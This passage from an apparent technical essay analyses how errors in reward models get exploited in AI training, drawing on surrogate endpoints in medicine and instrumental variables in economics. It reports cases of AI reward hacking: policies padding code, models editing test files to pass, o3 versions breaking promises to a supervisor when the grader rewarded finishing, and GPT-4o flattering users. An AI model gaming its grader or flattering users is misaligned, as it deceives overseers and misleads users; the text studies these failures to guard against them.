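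Neither point holds in general if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. The last column of the table replaces the bell-curve error with one from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep its variance at 1.

| Programs to choose from | Value of the winner, bell-curve error | Value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
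|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

The score's correlation with value is 0.71 in both columns, so a developer who checked only the correlation would see no difference. But an error above 5 occurs about three times in ten million under the bell curve and about once in 600 under the heavy-tailed distribution. A program with a score of 10 has an expected value of 5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, where such a high score is most likely due to a very large error. If value had the heavier tail instead, most of the top scores would reflect high value.

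Automatic tests can produce heavy-tailed errors. Most are small, but a program that overwrites the test files gets a perfect score whatever else it does. Searching fewer candidates limits the damage, including when a panel of judges supplies the score. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is less reliable. Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no penalty and still be no more useful than the starting policy.

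### Making programs longer

The reward model from the example with unreliable tests gave a program 0.43 for each unit of its test result and 0.29 for each standard deviation of length, although length had no value. The weight on length helps when choosing among ordinary programs. If value followed a bell curve with the same correlations, picking the highest-scoring of 100 programs would yield a value of 1.9 using this reward and 1.8 using the tests alone.

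In training, however, the policy can simply pad its programs. Suppose that raising correctness by c standard deviations costs c²/2 in effort or penalty, and that padding programs by l standard deviations costs only a tenth as much, l²/20. The policy then maximises

0.43c + 0.29l − c²/2 − l²/20,

which gives c = 0.43 and l = 2.9. The reward rises by 1.0, of which correctness contributes 0.18 and padding 0.82. Among the original programs, a reward that was higher by 1 went with a value that was higher by 1 on average. After training, the same increase comes with a gain in value of only 0.43. If padding were ten times cheaper still, the reward would rise by more than 8 and the gain in value would stay at 0.43.

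So far the padding only wastes space. But programs three standard deviations longer than usual may be hard to maintain, and labels collected on ordinary programs would contain little evidence of that.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A trial that waits for deaths or disability can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or easier result that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Ross Prentice proposed the first formal criterion for a good surrogate in 1989. It requires that, once we know a patient's surrogate S, knowing which treatment A they received tells us nothing more about their outcome Y:

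P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

The padded programs violate this condition because, among programs with the same reward, those written after training are less likely to be correct. But checking the condition directly requires outcome data for the new treatment, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's condition can mislead people who look only at averages. Suppose patients do well if their marker level is at least 1 and badly otherwise. Without treatment, everyone has a level of 1. Treatment raises it to 5 in a third of patients and lowers it to 0 in the rest. The average level rises from 1 to about 1.7, while the share of patients who do well falls from 100% to 33%.

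When a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, construct a case in which the two are almost perfectly correlated. In one version, half the patients are in good general health, which adds 10 to both the surrogate and the outcome. Treatment adds 1 to every patient's surrogate and subtracts 1 from every patient's outcome, and each measurement also includes random noise with variance 1. If a coin toss decides who receives treatment, the correlation between surrogate and outcome is 0.94. Nearly all of it comes from differences in general health, which treatment doesn't change. A doctor who maximised the surrogate would treat every patient and make all their outcomes worse.

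People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, gave the drugs or a placebo to 1,498 patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

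A surrogate can also lead to bad decisions even when treatment changes it in the same direction as the outcome for every patient. In another example from Xu and colleagues, there is enough treatment for only half the patients. One group would gain 3 on both the surrogate and the outcome, and an equally large group would gain 5 on the surrogate but only 1 on the outcome. Choosing patients by the surrogate gives the treatment to the second group, so each treated patient gains 1 on the outcome. Choosing at random would give an average outcome gain of 2 per treated patient. A policy with limited effort to allocate has to make the same kind of choice among possible improvements.

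Randomised trials can reveal average effects on the surrogate and the outcome, but each patient receives only one of the treatments. The data therefore can't show whether the patients whose surrogate improves are the same ones whose outcome improves. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the surrogate in whichever way performs best in the worst case consistent with the data. When the data can't rule out a serious mismatch, this method gives the surrogate little or no weight.

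### The surrogate index at technology firms

Online platforms test thousands of product changes a year, mostly for a few weeks each, but care about effects over many months. A surrogate index combines several short-term measurements, such as clicks and return visits, into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Analysts fit it to past data and apply it to the short-term results of a new experiment.

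The index gives the true long-term effect only under strong assumptions. The change must affect the long-term outcome entirely through the short-term measurements. No hidden variable can affect both the measurements and the outcome, but free time, for example, probably does, because people with more of it are likely to click more now and also stay longer. The relationship in the past data must still hold in the new experiment.

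Noise in the measurements adds a further error. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) assumes that the treatment works through an unobserved state, such as customer satisfaction, and that each short-term measurement is a noisy reading of that state. If the errors in the readings are independent and each has the same variance as the state itself, an index built from k readings recovers a share k/(k + 1) of the true effect, which is 50% with one reading, 80% with four and 90% with nine.

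*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from 26 experts at 15 platforms and 4 universities of how well such methods work in practice. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the long-term measure itself, was often hard to improve on.

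The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that penalised clickbait and similar material. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

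The evidence that reversals are rare also has gaps. Few long experiments exist, and firms usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the data contain few extreme cases. One participant described how a surrogate can fail once a team aims at it. If engagement after 7 days has predicted engagement after 60 days in past experiments, a team could raise 7-day engagement by sending a notification every seven days, but this would break the relationship that made the measure useful. Most product tests compare a few changes designed for other reasons. Training searches directly for whatever raises the score, so training is closer to the notification example than to the typical Netflix test.

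### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an objective perfectly measures some of the things people value and omits the rest. In the paper's model, a person's utility increases with each of L attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI receives an objective that increases with only J of these attributes (J < L), and it keeps raising this objective towards the highest level the resources allow.

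In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

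| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because people gain more from revenue and engagement than they lose in diversity and well-being. But the AI keeps optimising after the losses exceed the gains. A small cut in any omitted attribute, such as diversity, always frees resources for something in the objective, so if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

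The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any sufficiently large change is either impossible or makes the world much worse. Diminishing returns are a typical reason. Then, for any level of utility and any incomplete objective, full optimisation ends below that level whatever route the AI takes, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not bounded in this way, some incomplete objective can be fully optimised without such a loss.

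These assumptions concern trade-offs and how far optimisation goes, and they are often only partly true. A program's correctness cannot fall below "never works", which limits the loss, and training usually stops well before the reward reaches its maximum. The theorem also does not show when the turning point will come.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. If the AI can hold every omitted attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitable objective is a gain in utility, but designers would have to protect attributes that they have not listed. The other remedy is to keep revising the objective so that it contains the attributes that matter most at the moment. In the recommender example, this would mean stopping midway, when all four attributes matter equally. The guarantee for this second remedy requires an AI that doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with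 the revisions. It also assumes that the person can see the current level of every attribute, so a person who can't see whether programs are correct won't know when to revise the objective.

### Removing one bias and strengthening another

Developers usually revise their objectives by finding a bias in the reward model and correcting it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can shift training toward another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a widely used reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in an answer. They did four training runs with no penalty and four with each of two penalty sizes.

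| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and its tendency to give in to users showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. The experiment gives less evidence about why. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score confident answers higher. Shorter answers also give the model less text in which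 to work out a fact, which could lower accuracy even if the model did not become more confident.

A simple model shows how the edit can have this effect. Suppose that length and confidence follow bell curves with variance 1 and correlation ρ in the starting policy's answers, and the reward gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.2. With the usual penalty of strength τ, training shifts average confidence by

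(0.2 + 0.3ρ) / τ.

If developers then remove the weight on length, the shift becomes 0.2/τ. With τ = 0.2:

| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting policy | Rise in confidence before the edit | Rise in confidence after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 |

In the first row, where longer answers hedge more, the reward for length had been limiting confidence, and removing it makes confidence rise four times as much. In the last row, the same edit to the same reward model reduces both length and overconfidence.

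The developers could not tell these cases apart by scoring the reward model on a fixed test set, because the test set, the reward model and the edit are identical in all three. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four starting policies for which every possible score on the fixed test distribution is the same, even scores that use the true value of each answer. Value rises in two of the four cases and falls in the other two, and within each pair, another bias changes in only one case.

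A second theorem shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart if they also evaluate the outputs of the policies trained before and after the edit, measuring the change in true value and in each of the other irrelevant features. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, since those changes define the outcomes. It is hard to apply because the developers lacked a measure of true value to begin with, so they would have to obtain trusted labels for the new outputs. They can also rule out side effects only in the features they measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and testing each correction with more than one starting policy.

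They also tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. It reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over a standard set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models tended to give shorter answers higher rewards after the correction, and in three of them the size of this correlation was larger than the original. Choosing the best of several answers with the corrected rewards improved results in some tests and worsened them in others. One model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

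Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. That doesn't mean most of them failed. Twelve reported gains in the trained policy's performance without reporting what happened to other biases. Developers could correct several biases at once or train against the worst of several correlated proxies, but they would still have to check the resulting policy.

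### Policies that learn what the grader wants

In the examples so far, the policy does not need to know how its work is scored. A capable language model can work out how it might be scored, and may learn to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares its developers' aims, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two.

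In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or the users by changing what the models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the two styles. If the model follows the grader, each copy will write code in the style its grader was described as rewarding.

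They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader over each of the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents instead put two of those three in conflict, the results changed much less over the run.

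Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
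|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only that case would have concluded that training had improved the model.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. The average effect of the grader's preference on coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models and from 2 to 15 in another.

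Errors in the reward are more dangerous when a policy pursues the grader's approval. Such a policy can exploit any error it learns about, including errors that never appeared in training, whereas a policy that has only learned to write long programs exploits one error, the weight on length.

### User ratings and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which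 had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, gave the simpler explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The ratings had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But agreeable answers can earn better ratings, and adding a new reward reduces the relative influence of the others even if nobody changes them. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

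The checks before release mostly looked good, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but the trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared much of the error in the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them because the metrics looked good. It has since said that such concerns can block a release even when the metrics look good.

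### Harmless and helpful errors

Some errors in a reward do no damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which makes an output more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average. In their simplest case, the speed at which training raises an output's score inside the policy is

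(probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward).

An error therefore has little effect if the output is initially very unlikely. It is also usually harmless if the wrong reward is still below the average reward at the start, unless the output is one of the best available. For example, marking a bad program as slightly less bad than it is will not make the policy write it more often.

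Errors in the reward can even help training. Suppose the assistant writes a broken program 89% of the time, a partly working one 10% of the time and a fully working one 1% of the time, and these are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Training raises each program's score at a speed equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.06. The speed is 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044 for the partly working program and 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0094 for the fully working one. The partly working program gains almost five times as fast, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can remain stuck near such an output for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward wrongly gives partly working programs 0, their score falls slightly while that of the fully working program still rises. Partial credit can therefore slow training when partly correct answers are much more common than fully correct ones.

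The usual measure of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues designed alternatives that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, though sometimes poorly even so. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the best score on a standard benchmark produced the weakest policy.

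The theory covers one prompt, a simplified kind of policy and exact calculation of each training step. Its guarantee for unlikely outputs holds only below a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. An error that is harmless in a short training run can decide the outcome of a long one. For example, an exploit that appears once in 10,000 programs has a 1% chance of turning up among 100 programs and a 63% chance among 10,000.

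## Instrumental variables

Training exploits wrong weights in a reward model, so it helps to estimate the weights correctly. When a feature is noisy or confounded, econometricians often use an instrument, a variable that shifts the feature and affects the result only through it. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with airline tickets. Fares and sales both rise around holidays, so a simple comparison can suggest that higher fares attract passengers. Fuel costs also change fares, but they do not follow the holiday calendar. If sales fall when fuel costs push fares up, the higher fares are the likely reason. The economist Philip Wright introduced the method in a 1928 book on tariffs for animal and vegetable oils, and later economists applied it to badly measured variables.

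### Three conditions and a ratio

Let V = βX + u, where X is the cause of interest and u is everything else that affects the result V. In the airline example, V is sales, X is the fare and u includes the holidays. Ordinary regression gives the wrong β because X and u are correlated. An instrument Z has to change X (relevance), be unrelated to the other causes of V (independence), and affect V only through X (exclusion). Taking the covariance of each side of the equation with Z gives

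Cov(Z, V) = β · Cov(Z, X) + Cov(Z, u).

Independence and exclusion together make the last term zero, so

β = Cov(Z, V) / Cov(Z, X).

If Z has only two values, as in a coin flip, this ratio is the difference in average V between the two values divided by the difference in average X. Suppose a rise in fuel costs adds $20 to the fare, and sales fall by 4%. The estimated effect is a 0.2% loss in sales per dollar. But higher fuel costs may also lead some drivers to fly instead. If that adds 2% to sales, the observed fall is only 2%, and the estimate is half the true effect.

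Researchers can use data to test whether an instrument is relevant, but Wu and colleagues describe exclusion as untestable. A small violation of exclusion does more harm when the instrument is weak, because the error in the estimate is Cov(Z, u) / Cov(Z, X). For example, if the instrument has a direct effect of 0.02 on the rating, the error is 0.04 when the instrument shifts the feature by 0.5, and 0.4 when it shifts the feature by 0.05. Weak instruments also require more data. An instrument with a correlation of 0.1 with the cause needs about 100 times as many observations as ordinary regression for the same precision.

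### A second reading as an instrument

Developers can correct for a noisy feature by measuring it twice. Suppose ratings depend on correctness, V = βC + u, and two sets of tests give S₁ = C + ε₁ and S₂ = C + ε₂. If the errors are classical and unrelated to each other, S₂ is an instrument for S₁. It correlates with S₁ because both measure correctness, and its own error has no connection with the rating or with ε₁. The ratio is

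Cov(S₂, V) / Cov(S₂, S₁) = β · Var(C) / (Var(C) + Cov(ε₁, ε₂)).

If the errors are independent, the instrument recovers the true effect, β, however noisy the tests are. With a reliability ratio of 0.5, ordinary regression on one set of tests gives half of β, and regression on the average of the two sets gives two thirds.

Now suppose the two sets of tests share half of their error variance, perhaps because both omit the same difficult case. If Var(C) = 1 and the error variance is 1, the covariance of the errors is 0.5, and the ratio is β/1.5, which is only two thirds of the effect.

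The same calculation removes the false weight on length in the example with unreliable tests, where length was worth nothing but had a correlation of 0.5 with correctness. Length has no measurement error, so it can serve as its own instrument, and S₂ serves as the instrument for S₁. With β = 1:

| Errors in the two sets of tests | Effect of correctness, tests alone | Weight on tests, with length included | Weight on length |
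|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half the variance shared | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

If we reran the same tests on another server, only errors caused by server faults would be independent. A badly written test would fail the same correct program both times. Two AI judges trained on similar data are also likely to make some of the same mistakes.

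Pass/fail marks need more care because their errors depend on whether the program is correct. Suppose each of two tests independently gives the wrong mark 10% of the time, and half the programs are correct. Ordinary regression on one test's marks then gives 0.8 times the true effect, and using the other test as an instrument gives 1.25 times the true effect, so the true effect lies between the two estimates.

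Experimental economists use repeated measurements in this way. In typical data, error makes up about half the variance in answers to a survey question about someone's appetite for risk. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a method that uses two answers from the same person as instruments for each other and combines the two estimates. They applied their techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students, who had money at stake in their answers. When they repeated three classic experiments, allowing for measurement error changed the results substantially. The approach is promising for AI training because second ratings and second sets of tests are fairly easy to collect. But it assumes that a person's errors on the two occasions are unrelated, which may be false if the person misunderstands the question in the same way both times.

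### Car prices and unobserved quality

The closest economic precedent for a confounded reward model is the study of demand for products whose quality the researcher cannot fully observe. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) estimated demand for nearly all the car models sold in the United States over 20 years. The data included prices, sales and features such as weight and fuel efficiency, but not everything buyers see, such as how stylish a car is. Cars that are better in these unrecorded ways tend to cost more but can still sell well, so buyers appear less sensitive to price than they are.

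For example, let a car's appeal be δ = q − p, where q is unobserved quality and p is the price, and let p = q + k, where k is a cost unrelated to quality. If q and k each have variance 1, regressing appeal on price gives a slope of −0.5, half the true effect of −1. If buyers care three times as much about quality, so that δ = 3q − p, the slope is +0.5, and higher prices appear to attract buyers. The cost k is a valid instrument. In both cases, its covariance with appeal is −1 and its covariance with price is 1, so their ratio is −1, the true effect.

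Good cost data are scarce, so Berry and colleagues also drew instruments from the features of competing cars. A car with many close rivals can't carry a large mark-up, so its rivals' features affect its price. These instruments work only if unobserved quality is unrelated to the observed features, which the paper calls "a strong assumption". Ponder and Seo point out that later studies of this kind have also relied on it. The assumption may well be false, since a company that builds a powerful car is likely to spend more on the interior too. When economists relaxed it and reanalyzed the original car data, the average estimated price sensitivity doubled, which suggests that the instruments had removed only part of the bias.

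A reward model that receives length but not correctness has the same problem, with length in place of price. The assumption about rivals' features would be even harder to defend for programs, because one assistant produces both the observed and unobserved features of each answer.

### Instruments in choice models

With numerical ratings, developers can use two-stage least squares, which predicts the feature from the instrument and then regresses the rating on the prediction. This method doesn't carry over to preference labels. Replacing a feature such as length with its predicted value moves the prediction error into the unobserved part of the choice. Like other hidden variation, that error shrinks the weights of a logistic regression. If the true weight is 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 2, the estimated weight is only about 0.65, even with a perfect instrument.

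Berry and colleagues dealt with this by working backwards from market shares. In the simplest version of their model, a product's average appeal can be calculated from its share s_j and the share s₀ of people who buy nothing:

δ_j = ln(s_j) − ln(s₀).

Appeal is a weighted sum of the price, the observed features and unobserved quality, so the usual instrumental formula applies to it. The full model lets tastes vary between buyers and finds δ_j numerically. Both versions need many purchases of each product to measure its share accurately, but most preference datasets contain only one or a few comparisons for each answer.

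*A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2009) describes a method that does not need market shares. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the assistant should write at greater length. The developers first regress length on the toss and the other recorded features, and keep the residual, the part of length that these do not explain. They then fit the choice model with both actual length and the residual as features. Length is related to hidden quality only through the residual, so including the residual controls for the confounding, and the weight on length is the effect of length itself. The standard errors must account for the residual being an estimate.

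Petrin and Train tested the method on data from 11,810 US households in 172 local markets, which chose among an aerial, ordinary cable, premium cable and satellite television. The uncorrected estimates implied that higher prices increased demand, presumably because more expensive cable packages had better programmes. In the corrected estimates, higher prices reduced demand, and the market-share method gave very similar results.

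Developers who use a control function should include the residual when they fit the weights but leave it out of the reward used in training. Suppose the fitted weights are 0 on length and 0.5 on the residual, because the assistant tends to write more when its program is correct. The residual then helps predict which of the old programs are good. But if a policy in training pads its programs, the padding also raises the residual, and a reward that includes the residual will rise by 0.5 for each standard deviation of padding.

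The correction can also change the unit of reward. In one of the models that Petrin and Train describe, the residual explains some of the randomness in people's choices, which makes the other weights larger. If the residual explains half of the previously unexplained variance, those weights grow by a factor of 1.41. Developers would then need to adjust the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

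A simple residual is not enough when hidden quality changes the strength of the instrument's effect. Petrin and Train give the example of a monopolist whose mark-up depends on demand for unobserved attributes. An instruction to write at length could cause the same problem if it lengthened hard programs more than easy ones.

### Candidate instruments for AI oversight

In a reward model, the cause is a feature of the answer and the result is the label, so an instrument for that feature has to change the answer.

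Rater leniency is not a valid instrument here, even if raters are assigned at random. Economists have used the random assignment of court cases to judges to estimate how a prison sentence affects a defendant's later life. That works because a stricter judge changes the sentence, which is the cause being studied. A more lenient rater doesn't change the program, so leniency fails relevance, and it changes the label directly, so it also fails exclusion. If raters compare two programs, leniency may not affect the label at all.

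Random assignment of reviewers is more useful for estimating the effects of approval. Suppose strict reviewers approve 50% of the programs they receive for deployment, and 2% of all the programs they receive later fail in use. For lenient reviewers, the figures are 70% and 5%. Rejected programs never run, so the extra 3 percentage points of failures come from the extra 20 points of approvals. This means that 15% of the programs that only lenient reviewers approve fail, compared with 4% of those that strict reviewers approve. The calculation assumes that lenient reviewers would approve everything strict reviewers do, and that reviewers affect failures only through approval, not by fixing bugs. This method can't estimate the failure rate of programs that both kinds of reviewer reject.

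Randomly giving some evaluators more time or better tools also leaves the program unchanged, but it may change what they believe about the program. If evaluators report how likely they think the program is to be correct, this random assignment could serve as an instrument for estimating how that belief affects the rating. The exclusion restriction is doubtful, though, because a debugger can also reveal slow or untidy code, and extra time may make people more patient or more bored.

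*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) provides evidence that such treatments affect labels. Participants saw normally hidden information about the rewards, were trained to follow a particular preference model, or answered a reworded question. Each treatment significantly affected the preferences they expressed, for at least one of the models tested. This is encouraging for relevance, but training people in how to choose changes more than their knowledge of the answers, so it would be a poor instrument for that knowledge.

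Randomised tools can still help with Xing's problem, in which three different accounts fitted a 55% win rate for the longer program. Suppose a debugger gives evaluators full attention (β = 1) and leaves any taste for length unchanged. The longer program will still win 55% of the time if the two are nearly equal in value, 88% if it has a large advantage that evaluators had barely noticed, and 17% if it is much worse and had benefited from a taste for length. More generally, if attention rises and the default leaning stays the same, developers can tell which program is better from the direction in which the win rate moves. They can tell how much better it is only if they know how far attention rose.

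Randomised rewrites are the best of these candidates because they change the answer itself. If the rewriter controls length exactly, a simple comparison between the two groups is enough. But a language model asked to lengthen programs will lengthen some more than others, perhaps those that were already good. Comparing programs by their actual length would then reintroduce the confounding. Using the random instruction as an instrument avoids this.

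The rewrite must still change only length. Suppose the instruction to lengthen programs adds 0.5 standard deviations of length on average but introduces a bug into 4% of them, and each bug lowers the rating by 2. The bugs reduce the average rating by 0.08, so the estimated effect of length is too low by 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. Developers can run both groups of programs through the rewriter and instruct it to keep the length the same in one group. This cancels the errors that any rewriting introduces, but not those specific to lengthening.

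### The proposal for response templates

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends instrumental variables as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what people want. Fokoué suggests using a randomly assigned response template as the instrument, which fixes the format of an answer independently of its content, and argues that the ratio of covariances then gives the effect of response quality on preference, unaffected by surface features such as length and confident tone.

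The template is random, so it satisfies independence, but it is not a valid instrument for quality. A template that changes only the format has no effect on quality, so it fails relevance, and it can affect people's preferences through the format, which violates exclusion. Suppose a template raises ratings by 0.3 because it looks tidy and also happens to improve quality by 0.05. If the true effect of quality is 1, ratings rise by 0.35 in total, and the estimated effect of quality is 0.35/0.05 = 7. The same template would be a good instrument for format, and developers who knew that format was worthless could use the resulting estimate to remove the effect of format from the reward.

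Fokoué also simulates reward hacking, but with double machine learning, which adjusts for recorded variables, rather than with an instrument. In the simulation, a hidden variable raises both the quality and the length of answers, and preferences depend on quality alone. Ordinary regression of preference on length and a noisy measure of quality gives length a weight of about 0.53. The double machine learning model removes the parts of preference and measured quality that length predicts, then relates the remainders, and it gives length a weight of about zero.

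This result is weaker than it looks. In a linear model, removing the influence of length from both variables gives measured quality exactly the same weight as ordinary regression. The procedure doesn't estimate a weight for length, so the weight of zero comes from leaving length out of the reward. That is right in the simulation, where length is worthless by construction, but it would be wrong wherever length had value. The false weight of 0.53 arises because the measure of quality is noisy, and a second measure with independent errors would be a suitable instrument.

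A search found no applied tests of instrumental variables on reward models trained from preferences. The nearest work is on confounding without instruments. In a case study, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) varies how strongly the type of prompt is linked to what the user wants from the answer, and tests reward models on prompts labelled by both the usual and the opposite objective. To reduce this confounding, it proposes adversarial training, which adds a competing training objective while the model learns how to represent the data. For now, the case for using instruments on reward models rests on theory and on their record in economics.

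### When the label rewards appearances

Instruments can correct for a noisy or confounded cause, but not for bias in the label. In the earlier example, evaluators' ratings equal C + 0.4L although length is worth nothing. A perfectly executed random rewrite would give length a weight of 0.4, which is its true effect on the ratings. A policy trained on the resulting reward would still pad its programs.

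The same applies to correctness. Suppose developers plant bugs in randomly chosen programs, each bug lowers the program's true value by 2, and evaluators notice half of them. Each bug then lowers ratings by 1 on average, so the estimated weight on correctness is half of what it should be. More programs, more evaluators or a stronger instrument would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Planted bugs may also be easier to spot than the ones an assistant makes.

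An instrument such as random padding can at least separate two explanations for a weight on length. Padding will change the ratings if evaluators like length for its own sake, but not if length gets a weight only because long programs are more often correct. If evaluators do like length for its own sake, the developers still have to decide whether they are right to.

### Two proxies for a hidden confounder

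When no instrument is available, developers may still have imperfect proxies for the confounder. Proximal causal inference, which Miao and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses two such proxies. The first may be related to the cause but must have no direct connection with the result. The second may be related to the result, but the cause must not affect it. The two proxies must also be unrelated to each other once the confounder is accounted for.

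In an earlier example, explanations appeared to add 1.2 points to a program's rating only because beginners gave higher ratings and received more explanations. Suppose nobody records who is a beginner. The developers do know whether each user's prompt contains beginner's vocabulary, and whether the user gave a high rating to a fixed sample answer. Each sign is present for 80% of beginners and 20% of experts, and half the users are beginners. With ratings measured from the experts' average, the data look like this:

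| Explanation | Beginner's vocabulary | Average rating | Share who rated the sample answer highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.88 | 76% |
| Yes | No | 1.00 | 50% |
| No | Yes | 1.00 | 50% |
| No | No | 0.12 | 24% |

Among the programs with explanations, the average rating is 0.88 higher when the last column is 76% than when it is 50%, and the programs without explanations show the same relationship. Statisticians call this relationship a bridge function because it connects an observed proxy to the effect of the unobserved confounder. Among all users, 50% rated the sample answer highly. At 50%, the average rating is 1.00 both with and without an explanation, so the estimated effect of an explanation is zero, which is correct.

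Using the proxies as ordinary control variables would work less well, because each is only a noisy measure of the user's type. Controlling for the sample rating alone reduces the false effect from 1.2 to 0.88, and controlling for both proxies reduces it to about 0.64. The proximal method in effect uses the sample rating in place of the confounder and the vocabulary as an instrument for the sample rating, much as a second set of tests can be an instrument for the first.

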